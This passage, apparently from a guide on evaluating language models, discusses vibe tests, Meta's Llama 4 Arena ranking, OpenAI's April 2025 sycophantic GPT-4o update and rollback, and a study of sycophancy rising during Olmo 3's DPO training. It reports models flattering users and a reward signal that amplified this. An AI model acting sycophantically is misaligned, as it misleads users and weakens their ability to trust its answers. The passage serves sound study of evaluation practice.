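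Vibe tests, in which developers try a model by hand, can find problems that benchmark scores miss. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a bug during supervised training of its SmolLM3 model discarded the instructions that told the model which character to play, so the model tended to switch character mid-conversation. Fixing the bug had no effect on the benchmark scores. Hugging Face advises developers to run vibe tests even when the evaluations look fine.

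A high ranking in a public vote can also be misleading. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it cited second place on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous answers. According to Lambert, the company had entered a special version whose long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji appealed to voters. The Arena later ranked the model Meta had released far down the list.

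### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that a release decision can go wrong despite several kinds of testing. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably amplified the problem.

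The offline evaluations and the live test had looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The expert testers hadn't flagged it by name either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update just because some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. It chose to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

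The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could undo the mistake without retraining because the older model was still available.

A larger live test might not have helped. More votes reduce random error but don't change what the votes measure, and people may like a flattering answer when they first read it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For choosing a checkpoint, a few hundred labels from experts who know what to look for may therefore be more useful than many thousands of quick votes.

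OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It made these commitments four days after the rollback began, so they don't show how well the new process works.

Sycophancy can also increase when nobody rewards it directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at each stage of training. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model produced a higher rate than training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Ai2's published benchmarks for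 Olmo 3 don't include a sycophancy test, so Ai2 could not have detected this change from the average score.
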